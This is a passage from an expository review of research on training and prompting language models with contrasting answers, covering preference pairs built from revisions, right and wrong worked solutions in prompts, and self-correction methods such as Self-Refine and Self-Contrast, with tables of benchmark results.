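Training should sometimes make the chosen answers less likely. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that a pair shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good. If the chosen answers deserve 8 out of 10 and the model's own usually deserve 9, making the chosen answers more likely could harm the model. They therefore propose two losses. APO-zero makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and APO-down makes both less likely but lowers the likelihood of the rejected ones more. As expected, APO-down worked best on a dataset in which weaker models had written most of the chosen answers.

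D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also propose a way to make the pairs. Two answers written separately differ in many ways, such as length, tone, order and facts, and most of these differences have nothing to do with why one is better. When the answers differ in fewer ways, there are fewer possible reasons for the label, as with Winston's near misses. The researchers therefore use a draft from the model as the rejected answer, and have a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, improve it with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen answer. In one draft, the model writes that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo keeps the outline and corrects the number to three.

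The stronger model's involvement could by itself explain any gain, so the researchers included a control in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch. The two answers in a pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens for the revisions and 24% for the control. The researchers also tested pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers written by the model being trained. All the sets used the same 32,000 prompts, and training always started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 41.45% on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the change in that score, in percentage points, for the best of 18 saved versions, with the average of all 18 in brackets.

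| Chosen answer | Imitation | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised draft | +0.65 (−0.91) | +0.55 (−1.68) | +7.65 (+2.93) |
| Written from scratch by the stronger model | +2.45 (+0.49) | −5.00 (−6.94) | −1.70 (−2.72) |
| Better of the model's own two answers | +0.65 (−0.91) | +4.00 (+0.56) | +4.65 (+0.02) |

With either contrastive loss, training on revisions worked much better than training on answers written from scratch, although the same strong model produced both. With imitation, which ignores the rejected answer, the answers written from scratch worked better. The revisions' advantage therefore comes from how they relate to the drafts, not from their own quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss trains the model on any difference between the two answers, whether or not it matters, and that most of the differences in a revised pair are improvements.

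However, the benefit of the revisions depended on the loss. With plain DPO they brought almost no gain on this test, and the model's own answers worked better. On a later version of the test, DPO with revisions gained at most 5.05 points, close to the 5.95 for APO-zero, so the size of the difference between the losses is uncertain. The findings of Razin and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the difference. A revision shares most of its content with the draft, so lowering the draft's probability may also lower the revision's, and APO-zero counteracts this by explicitly raising the probability of the revision. Similar wording alone doesn't cause the problem, since edit distance failed to predict it, but a pair that makes the reason for the preference clear may still need a loss that keeps the better answer's probability from falling.

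## Right and wrong worked solutions in a prompt

Preference training can use thousands of pairs, whereas a prompt has room for only a few worked solutions. A wrong solution in the prompt helps only if the model recognises the mistake from the text and avoids it in a different problem. Experiments in 2022 and 2023 cast doubt on whether models do this, because demonstrations with invalid reasoning worked almost as well as those with valid reasoning.

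### Demonstrations with invalid reasoning

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave GSM8K word problems to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid chain of thought adds 32 + 42 = 74 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, then computes 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39. The 6 has no source in the problem and the steps don't answer the question, although the final answer is correct.

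| Demonstrations in the prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning, correct answer | 39.5% |
| Numbers and wording in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Numbers and wording unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Demonstrations with invalid reasoning kept 73% of the gain that valid reasoning brought over demonstrations with answers alone. The model rarely imitated the invalid steps, and when it reached the right answer, its reasoning was almost always sound. On 196 problems, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer, and on 62 of these it was the prompt with invalid reasoning.

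Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it what a solution should look like. The last two rows of the table support this. The steps in a demonstration have to address its question and come in a sensible order, even if they don't follow logically from one another. None of the changes to the demonstrations made much difference to Flan-PaLM, a Google model whose training had included worked solutions to similar problems.

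Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on 23 harder tasks with Codex, a model trained heavily on computer code. On average, prompts with invalid reasoning again performed almost as well as those with valid reasoning, and better than those with answers alone. The researchers also found errors in the published prompts for three of the tasks. One prompt replaces −41 × −3 with −61 × −3 partway through and still gives 123, the answer to the first multiplication.

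In both studies, the demonstrations presented the invalid reasoning as correct. A model that ignores an unmarked error might still use one that the prompt labels as wrong.

### Shuffled solutions as negatives

Chia and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with contrastive chain of thought. Each of the four demonstrations in their prompt has a question, a correct explanation and an explanation marked as wrong. The model then gets a new question and writes an explanation and answer.

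A program makes the wrong explanations from the correct ones. It finds the numbers, equations and names in the correct text, then shuffles them among the places where they occurred and leaves the other words unchanged. In the letter-writing example, James writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week. The correct explanation gives 3 × 2 = 6 pages a week for each friend, 6 × 2 = 12 pages a week in total, and 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. After shuffling, James writes each friend 12 × 52 = 624 pages a week, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pages every week and 6 × 2 = 12 pages a year.

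This method needs no human to invent or label mistakes, but the results don't look like mistakes a pupil would make. The shuffled solution follows no rule, unlike Raphael's subtraction, which consistently follows a wrong one.

Chia and colleagues tested the prompts with GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. The first five sets below contain mathematics problems, and the last two contain factual questions that take several steps to answer.

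| Test | Answers only | Correct explanations | Correct and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| GSM-Hard | 11.2% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| AQuA | 29.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| SVAMP | 69.3% | 67.2% | 81.6% |
| ASDiv | 75.8% | 70.8% | 84.4% |
| Bamboogle | 12.0% | 40.8% | 56.8% |
| StrategyQA | 59.4% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

The gains are large, but two features of the results cast doubt on whether the model learned from the mistakes. The first comes from a preliminary experiment with five kinds of wrong explanation, adapted from Wang and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and Bamboogle.

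| Wrong explanation added to the correct one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Invalid reasoning | 60.8% |
| Irrelevant numbers and names | 64.3% |
| Irrelevant wording | 64.9% |
| Wording in the wrong order | 65.8% |
| Numbers and names in the wrong order | 66.6% |

Wrong solutions with invalid reasoning helped least, although they are the only kind that resembles a mistake in logic. Solutions with irrelevant wording helped more, even though the one for the chocolate problem is about a woman growing her hair for a donation, which is unlikely to help the model avoid a mistake with chocolates. The ranking is uncertain because Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and shuffled numbers and names beat invalid reasoning there by 8 points, or ten questions. The invalid chocolate solution is also a poor near miss, since it changes nearly every step and still arrives at the correct answer,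 39.

The other reason for doubt is that the baseline, a prompt whose demonstrations have correct explanations, did worse than one with answers alone on SVAMP, ASDiv and StrategyQA. Part of the improvement on those datasets may therefore only make up for a poor prompt. Compared with the better of the two baselines, the gain falls from 13.6 to 8.6 points on ASDiv and from 10.4 to 6.8 on StrategyQA.

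The experiment also lacks a control for the longer prompt, such as a second correct explanation in place of the wrong one.

### Fixed and retrieved examples

A later comparison in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) did not reproduce the improvement. It tested several kinds of prompt on a later version of GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, using nine sets of questions that covered mathematics, general knowledge, simple puzzles, law and news headlines.

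| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct solutions | 61.2% | 64.2% |
| Fixed right and wrong solutions | 57.0% | 59.6% |
| Fixed right and wrong solutions, with explanations of the mistakes | 60.3% | 61.1% |
| Retrieved correct solutions | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| Retrieved correct solutions and explained mistakes | 66.0% | 68.2% |

"Fixed" means that every question in a set comes with the same demonstrations. Fixed pairs of right and wrong solutions lowered average accuracy by more than 4 points in both models. The drop was smaller when each mistake came with an explanation. The biggest drop was on Bamboogle, where Llama's accuracy fell from 51% to 25%. In the last two rows, a search through a memory of the model's earlier work finds examples similar to the new question. The memory includes mistakes that a stronger model has corrected.

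Most of the benefit for GPT-3.5 came from the relevance of the examples. Retrieving relevant correct solutions raised accuracy by 3.8 points over ordinary demonstrations, and including mistakes added another 1.0 point. For Llama, the gains were 1.8 and 2.3 points. The entries for mistakes also contain a correction, an explanation and a general principle, so the wrong solutions may not account for all of the second gain.

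On GSM8K, the conflict with the 2023 results comes mainly from the baseline. With contrastive demonstrations, GPT-3.5 scored 79.0% in the earlier study and 77.2% in the later one. With ordinary demonstrations, it scored 69.2% in the earlier study and 79.3% in the later one. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different versions of the model and different samples of questions. On Bamboogle, the contrastive prompt itself also scored lower in the later study, at 49% compared with 56.8%.

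Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, compared two prompts using GPT-3.5. The baseline prompt contained two randomly chosen correct examples. The other contained one right and one wrong example, each retrieved for its similarity to the new question. GPT-3.5 did worse with the second prompt on all seven tests, solving 71.7% of GSM8K problems compared with 77.7% for the baseline.

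Retrieval therefore doesn't guarantee that a wrong example helps. In this experiment, the two examples also answered different questions, so they had no common anchor. The model could not compare two solutions to the same question and find the step where they differ, as a pupil can with 251 and 351. The wrong example also replaced a correct one.

Liang and colleagues used the model's wrong solutions more effectively, to choose demonstrations. They searched for correct solutions to problems similar to those the model had got wrong, and put only the correct solutions in the prompt. One version of this method reached 78.6% on GSM8K.

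A more precise kind of retrieval chooses examples based on the mistake the model is likely to make. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, applied it to models that answer questions about pictures. They ran each model on a labelled collection and stored its mistakes. For a new picture, the model makes a provisional guess, and the method retrieves stored pictures that the model wrongly gave a similar answer. If it guesses "fox sparrow", the prompt might include a picture of a song sparrow that it once mislabelled as a fox sparrow, now with the correct name.

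This works for bird species because the same confusions recur. In a test on fine-grained categories, 94.2% of the wrong answers repeated a confusion already in the collection. For open-ended questions, only 3.0% did, so Zhao and Yu match answers by meaning instead of exact wording. Their method beat the best prompts based only on similar examples by an average of 3.3 to 9.7 points, depending on the model. It used 12 to 20 examples, while the other methods used 32.

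The stored pictures act much like hard negatives, but the prompt labels them correctly, so the experiment is stronger evidence for choosing informative examples than for showing wrong solutions.

### Real mistakes without explanations

The most extensive test of right and wrong solutions to the same problem used mistakes that models had really made. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, worked with seven models and four sets of mathematics problems. They compared three prompts, each with eight demonstrations:

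- a question and a correct solution
- a question, a wrong solution and a correct solution
- a question, a wrong solution, an explanation of the mistake and a correct solution

The wrong solutions came from older or weaker models, and checking the final number confirmed that they were wrong. GPT-4 wrote the explanations. One problem has 20 cookies in a bag, 4 bags in a box and 20 calories in each cookie. The wrong solution computes 20 × 20 = 400 calories in a bag, then divides by 4 to get 100 in a box. The correct solution finds 80 cookies and multiplies by 20 to get 1,600 calories in a box. A reader comparing the two can see that the wrong one divides where it should multiply, even without an explanation.

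The models solved new problems, judged whether given solutions were right, judged single steps in one of the problem sets, and corrected wrong solutions. Prompts that showed right and wrong solutions without explanations beat prompts that included explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, problem set and task, and beat prompts with only correct solutions in 85%. The size of the advantage depended on the task.

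| Task | Advantage over correct solutions alone | Advantage over explained mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a complete solution | 5.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Correct a wrong solution | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| Solve a new problem | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |

The first two tasks involve wrong solutions, so demonstrations that include some have an obvious advantage. A wrong solution followed by a right one is an exact example of the correction task. Only the task in the last row tests whether seeing old mistakes helps a model avoid new ones, and it shows the smallest benefit. The pairs beat correct solutions alone in 22 of its 28 comparisons.

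Almost half of the total gain in solving came from two versions of Command R+ on GSM8K. The original rose from 69.7% to 79.9%, and the later version from 75.6% to 86.3%.

To control for length, Alazraki and colleagues also tried 14 correct demonstrations, which take up about as much space as eight pairs. The pairs did better in over 80% of cases. This is a stronger control than any in the 2023 study, because the extra examples also show the model new problems. However, the two large gains nearly disappear. With 14 correct demonstrations, the two versions of Command R+ reached 77.2% and 85.2%, which is 2.7 and 1.1 points below their scores with the pairs. Command R, its later version and WizardLM solved more GSM8K problems with the 14 correct demonstrations than with the pairs.

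There is better evidence that the pairs helped models to recognise mistakes. Four expert annotators rated 300 explanations that models wrote while judging GSM8K solutions, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average rating was 0.68 after correct demonstrations, 0.98 after pairs and 1.01 after pairs with explanations.

In one case, the solution uses x for the number of fish in an aquarium but never calculates x. When the prompt contained only correct demonstrations, the model labeled this solution correct and gave its answer as 14 fish, a number that doesn't appear in it. When the prompt paired correct and incorrect solutions, the model identified the missing final calculation. A model shown only correct solutions may simply be more likely to label a new one correct, which would also produce this result.

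### Why explanations helped in one study and not in the other

Li and colleagues found that explanations made fixed pairs more useful, by 3.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.6 for Llama. Alazraki and colleagues found that explanations made pairs less useful, by 1.9 points when solving new problems. Several differences in design could explain the conflicting results.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. On the two arithmetic sets in the 2026 study, GSM8K and GSM-Hard, explanations changed each model's accuracy by less than 1.5 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. GPT-3.5's large gains were on other tasks. Its accuracy rose from 35.8% to 55.8% on legal questions, and from 59.0% to 69.3% on puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. An explanation can make clear what such a task requires, which is already fairly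 clear in an arithmetic word problem. Competition mathematics fits this account less well, since explanations added 5.2 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.6 for Llama.

How much an explanation adds may also depend on the kind of mistake. If a solution divides by 4 instead of multiplying, comparing it with the correct solution already shows the error, so an explanation mostly repeats it. Li and colleagues reproduced the method of Chia and colleagues, which makes wrong solutions by shuffling correct ones. If they kept the shuffling, a reader would find it hard to say what went wrong, and an explanation would add more.

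Model size is a less convincing reason. A larger model may be better at spotting a mistake unaided, and most of the models in the 2025 study have between 35 and 141 billion weights. But Titan Text G1 Express, by far the weakest model in the study, also did better without explanations on three of the four problem sets.

Alazraki and colleagues point out that a model that has just read eight explanations of mistakes may begin its answer with another explanation, so they allowed very long answers to keep the solution from being cut off.

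### How a wrong solution can act without training

A wrong solution in a prompt can only alter how the model treats the rest of the text. It could do so by ruling out a wrong idea of what the user wants. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, describe prompting roughly as an average over such ideas, here called readings:

p(answer | question, prompt) ≈ Σ p(answer | question, reading) × p(reading | prompt)

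The sum covers all the readings the model might adopt. The demonstrations affect the second factor, which is the probability of each reading given the prompt.

Suppose a prompt shows one good answer, which is short, funny and written in British English. The user may care about any one of these features, with equal probability. If a new answer is funny with probability 0.9 when humour is the feature that matters and 0.2 otherwise, the overall probability of a funny answer is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.43. Adding a bad answer that is also short and British but serious raises this probability to 0.9, because only humour separates the two answers. If the bad answer were short, serious and American, either humour or British English could be the feature that matters, and the probability would be 0.55. This is Winston's argument for near misses, with probabilities in place of the list of "must" conditions.

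The same reasoning suggests why wrong solutions add so little in arithmetic. A correct demonstration of 325 − 74 = 251 already rules out Raphael's rule, which few models would have inferred anyway. Adding a wrong solution therefore rules out hardly any other interpretations.

Qiu and colleagues also show that demonstrations can lead a model to misread the task. They gave models 32 example sentences labelled positive or negative, then rewrote some of them to reverse their meaning. A sentence calling a film wonderful, for example, was changed to begin with "I can't say", and its label changed from positive to negative. Every label was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, sometimes below the accuracy with no examples. The researchers suggest that the model took the reversal of meaning to be part of the task. The models ranged from Llama 2 to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, and accuracy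 tended to fall more in smaller models. A correct label therefore doesn't guarantee that an example helps, and the same must hold for a wrong solution correctly marked as wrong.

The wrong solution may instead affect only the format of the answer. This would explain why hair donation stories helped with chocolate problems, and why the pairs in the 2025 study were so useful for correcting solutions. A model might also answer more carefully, or write more steps, once a prompt mentions that explanations can be wrong. None of these effects requires the model to identify the particular mistake. An informative control would swap the labels on the correct and wrong solutions, like the reversed preference pairs in training. If accuracy still rose, the contrast between right and wrong solutions could not be the reason.

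The third possibility, copying, makes wrong solutions harmful. When a model's action fails, such as a call to a software tool with a missing argument, the usual practice is to leave the failed call and its error message in the prompt and let the model try again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) compared the probability of the same call before and after this record appeared, in six small models with up to 1.7 billion weights. The record multiplied the odds of each token of the failed call by about 2.8. Among four possible calls, the failed call's share rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

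To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the call had worked. The call's presence in the prompt accounted for 83% of the effect, and the information that it had failed made little difference. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

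These results may not carry over fully to contrastive demonstrations. The models are tiny by current standards, and they were retrying the same task, whereas a wrong demonstration comes from a different problem. InstructGPT rarely copied invalid steps even when nothing marked them as wrong. Still, a model might copy a mistake shown in the prompt, and describing the mistake instead avoids that risk.

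### Contrasts in style and preference

If contrasts work by ruling out interpretations, they should be most useful when the goal is hard to put into words. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, tested such tasks, including answering cooking questions and writing Reddit replies. The positive example was the reply with the most votes, and the negative example was either the reply with the fewest votes or an answer the model had written without examples.

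They also included a task with an objective check, writing a sentence that contains five given words. Here the negatives were the model's own failed sentences. The table shows how often the model used all five words.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| Two good examples | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| One good and one bad example | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| Only an instruction that the model derived from the pair | 84.0% | 90.3% |
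| The pair and the derived instruction | 87.2% | 94.3% |

The second and third rows each contain two sample answers, so the pair's advantage doesn't come from having more examples. The bad example shows directly that leaving out a word is a failure, which a good example can only imply. The derived instruction alone kept part of the benefit, and adding it to the pair gave the best result.

The results for preferences are similar but harder to interpret. On Reddit data, GPT-3.5's answers after two good examples beat its answers without examples in 64% of cases. This rose to 76% when the prompt contained a good and a bad example and an instruction derived from them. These scores come from automatic judges, whose ratings agree only moderately with human votes. An instruction alone was not clearly better than ordinary good examples. Gao and Das suggest that such instructions can be too vague and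 that the preferences behind the votes were inconsistent.

As negative examples, the model's own answers worked about as well as unpopular human replies, and sometimes better. People often vote down a reply because it is rude, but these models are rarely rude, so a rude example illustrates a mistake they already avoid. Their own answers tend to be fluent but impersonal, which the prompt is meant to change. As with the bird pictures, the most useful negative example seems to be a mistake the model is likely to make.

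### Demonstrations for reasoning models

Developers now train many models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. If demonstrations mainly show what a solution looks like, these reasoning models should need them less, but the evidence is mixed. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that even correct worked demonstrations can lower the accuracy of reasoning models. When a demonstration and a new question are worded similarly, the model may treat them as equivalent and copy intermediate steps or even the conclusion. At other times it fails to apply a useful idea from the demonstration.

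*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite for models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Five worked examples raised the 32-billion-weight version's scores on all six problem sets, in one case from about 10% to 43.3%. The baseline prompt simply asked the question, and a score of 10% leaves a lot of room for improvement. As with the 2023 results for GPT-3.5, the size of the gain depends heavily on how well the baseline prompt works.

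Reasoning models can also follow wrong examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on sentiment classification with wrongly labeled examples in the prompt. The model tended to adopt those labels, even though they conflicted with what it had learned about the meanings of the words. Its chain of thought was longest when 75% of the examples had wrong labels, and shorter when all of them did, perhaps because the examples then no longer contradicted one another. InstructGPT, by contrast, had reasoned soundly when given demonstrations with invalid steps, although those demonstrations still ended in correct answers.

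These three studies vary whether a prompt includes demonstrations and whether the demonstrations' labels are correct. None gives a reasoning model both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, so the best evidence on such pairs still comes from older models that do not reason at length by default.

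## Reviewing an answer by comparison: Self-Contrast and reflection memory

In a review, the model reads an answer to the question it has to solve, usually its own, whereas the wrong solutions included as demonstrations in a prompt come from other problems. Early review methods showed the model one answer at a time and asked what was wrong with it. Self-Contrast (2024) shows it several answers that disagree. A 2026 method has the model compare its answer with corrected mistakes from similar problems, which it retrieves from a "reflection memory".

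### Criticising one answer at a time

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, then criticise and rewrite it for up to four rounds. The earlier answers and criticisms stay in the prompt so the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, by Pan, Saxon and colleagues, compares the model that needs correcting to a patient and the critic to a doctor, and in Self-Refine the same model fills both roles.

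Self-Refine improved style much more than mathematics. The preference score of GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% for GPT-4 and from 74.8% to 75.0% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The accuracy gain exceeded 5 points when the model received outside information about which answers were wrong.

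*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added such a source. After each attempt, an evaluator decides whether the model succeeded. If it failed, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and up to three reflections go into the prompt for the next attempt. The method completed 130 of 134 tasks in a simulated household, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. For these tasks, the evaluator was a simple rule that ended an attempt when the model kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer key.

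The Wikipedia experiment included a control in which the model saw its previous attempt but wrote no reflection. Writing a reflection improved the result by a further 8 points, so it helped more than seeing the failed attempt alone. However, the experiment still used the answer key to choose which questions the model should try again.

Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers once or twice without that information, and compared the results with revision guided by an answer key.

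| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are often related to the question. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer therefore makes it more likely to pick another option. Rewording the request did not turn the losses into gains.

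Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of Self-Refine's successes, a task in which the model writes a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts. Revision had raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the requirements were less clear in the first prompt than in the feedback prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

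### Finding an error and fixing it

A model may fail to correct itself because it can't find the error or because it can't fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. People without special expertise did the marking for four of the five kinds, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, did much worse, naming the right step or correctly reporting no mistake in 52.9% of cases.

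To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake, Tyen and colleagues deleted the chain of thought from the first mistake onwards. The model had up to eight tries to write a different version of that step, then continued to a new answer. They did not explain the mistake to it. As a control, they had it restart from a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired, restarting at the mistake | Wrong answers repaired, restarting at random |
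|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing nested brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

The model repaired about two to three times as many wrong answers when it knew where the mistake was, which is good evidence that finding errors was a large part of the problem. But in every puzzle it still left more than half of its wrong answers unrepaired. It also changed up to 11% of its right answers to wrong ones, because a chain of thought can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. In one example, PaLM 2 drops the word "hypochlorite" from a list halfway through sorting it, but includes it in the right place in the final answer.

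### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly confirms that finding errors is difficult. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a student's wrong solution and a correct reference solution, and they still had trouble locating the mistake. Giving a model both solutions therefore does not guarantee that it will notice the important difference between them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which studies how to get a model to flag a known error in its own reasoning, also identifies locating the error as the main constraint.

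Other results suggest that fixing errors is a serious problem too. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when the most suspicious words were pointed out. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gave small models the true answer before they revised their reasoning. As in ordinary problem solving, more reasoning was eventually associated with lower accuracy, even in models trained to reason at length.

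The form of the reflection also matters. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models find their errors more effectively when they reason in separate steps. The study used three stronger models, including GPT-5-mini, to judge where the errors were. All three picked the same step in only 51% of cases, so it isn't always clear where a solution goes wrong.

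Too much structure can hurt performance, though. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B assign each of its failures to one of five error types. On 100 difficult questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 38%, although chance could account for the drop (p = 0.059). In 96 of its first 100 diagnoses, the model attributed the failure to the formatting of the answer. It misjudged why these attempts had failed even though an answer key had already established that they had.

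Stronger models are not necessarily better at correcting themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors on GSM8K. One likely reason is that a strong model makes most of its errors on harder problems. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports that revision without outside help improved results, most consistently on tasks where the answer is easy to check, but some stronger models gained little.

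There is less evidence about the best models of 2026, and much of it is indirect. Zhang's study of when revisions can be trusted included models trained to reason, but they had already deliberated before the extra review, so the results don't isolate the effect of their training. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing a writer's age. It found that a model's explanation of its own error can be inconsistent with the same model's accuracy and confidence in other sessions. A convincing reflection is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood its mistake.

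### How Self-Contrast works

*Self-Contrast* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) begins by examining models' criticisms of their own answers. GPT-3.5 initially got 317 GSM8K problems wrong. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 48 of these and left 269 wrong, but it also changed 52 right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then had the model criticise each answer ten times with different prompts. For 53.5% of the 269 uncorrected answers, most of the criticisms found nothing wrong. For another 45.3%, the criticisms contradicted one another. The model reliably identified the error in only 0.4%.

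Their remedy is to ask the model how several answers differ instead of asking whether one answer is right. The full method has five steps:

1. The model writes between two and nine prompts for the problem, each describing a different way to approach it, and answers each prompt.
2. A clustering program sorts the answers into three groups by meaning and keeps the most central answer from each, which removes near-duplicates.
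3. The model compares the three answers in pairs. It states whether they differ, where they differ and what caused the difference.
4. It turns these differences into a checklist, with items such as rechecking a calculation or rereading the request.
5. It revises all three answers with the help of the checklist until they agree.

One example is translating a Chinese sentence that literally says a plan was executed by shooting. A literal approach gives "This plan was shot to death" and a freer one gives "This plan was axed". The model identifies the difference in verbs and adds to its checklist an instruction to look for metaphors in the original.

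The method compares answers that can't all be right without labeling any of them as better or worse, so the contrast has no positive or negative examples. Because the method uses no outside help, it counts as intrinsic self-correction.

A preliminary experiment tested whether comparing two answers helps more than just having a second one. GPT-3.5 received two of its own answers and either evaluated them or listed their differences before revising. On GSM8K, evaluating them changed accuracy by 0.1 points relative to the first answer, and comparing them raised it by 0.9. On SVAMP, a set of simpler problems, evaluating raised accuracy by 0.8 points and comparing by 2.5. The gains from comparing were small, and only the one on SVAMP was statistically clear.

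### Why two wrong answers can help

The most informative test used 200 problems from GSM8K. For each problem, the researchers prepared a correct solution, two wrong solutions with similar errors, and a third with a different error. The model reviewed one or two of these solutions and then gave its own answer.

| Solutions under review | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| One wrong solution | 70.1% |
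| Two wrong solutions with similar errors | 70.9% |
| Two wrong solutions with different errors | 75.5% |
| A right and a wrong solution | 83.6% |

Suppose a model makes two attempts at 325 − 74. In the first, it follows Raphael's rule and gets 351. In the second, it borrows properly but miscalculates 12 − 7 as 6 and gets 261. The attempts differ in whether they borrow and in the result for the tens column, so a checklist would have the model decide whether borrowing is necessary and recalculate that column. Doing both gives 251, which neither attempt reached. If the model had used Raphael's rule twice, both attempts would have given 351 and the checklist would have been empty, and their agreement might even have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

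The comparison therefore depends on the errors being at least partly independent. If a model gets the tens column wrong in 10% of its attempts because of random slips, two attempts will both get it wrong only 1% of the time. If it instead applies a faulty rule to 10% of problems, both attempts will be wrong on all of those problems, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

The second row of the table controls for the number of solutions. Adding a second wrong solution with a similar error gained 0.8 points, while adding one with a different error gained 5.4. The 4.6-point difference is about nine problems out of 200, so its exact size is uncertain. The last row is harder to interpret because the prompt already contained the correct answer. A control with only the correct solution would have shown whether the wrong one helped.

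The experiment also lacks a baseline in which the model answers without seeing an earlier solution. GPT-3.5, the model in most of the study's analyses, solves 76.6% of GSM8K this way. If this experiment also used GPT-3.5, reviewing one wrong solution lowered its accuracy below that level, and comparing two different wrong solutions brought it roughly back. Another of the study's experiments supports this reading, since GPT-3.5's accuracy was 8.4 points lower after reviewing first answers from the weaker Llama-2-70B than after reviewing its own. Models tend to accept the answer they are given, and a second answer that contradicts it may help mainly by making them less likely to accept the first.

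Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing solutions is easier for a model than evaluating one. In a manual check of 200 problems, GPT-3.5 correctly described the differences between a right and a wrong solution in 171 cases, and correctly evaluated the wrong solution on its own in 140. But only the first task included a correct solution, and describing a difference is also less demanding than deciding which solution is better.

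Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested that second ability in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* by showing a model two of its own responses from the same series of revisions and asking which was less toxic. The revisions reduced toxicity more often than the model identified the less toxic response, so a model can improve a text without being able to recognise the better version. Self-Contrast avoids part of this difficulty by asking only for differences, but the model still has to resolve them in the last step.

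### Comparison with majority voting

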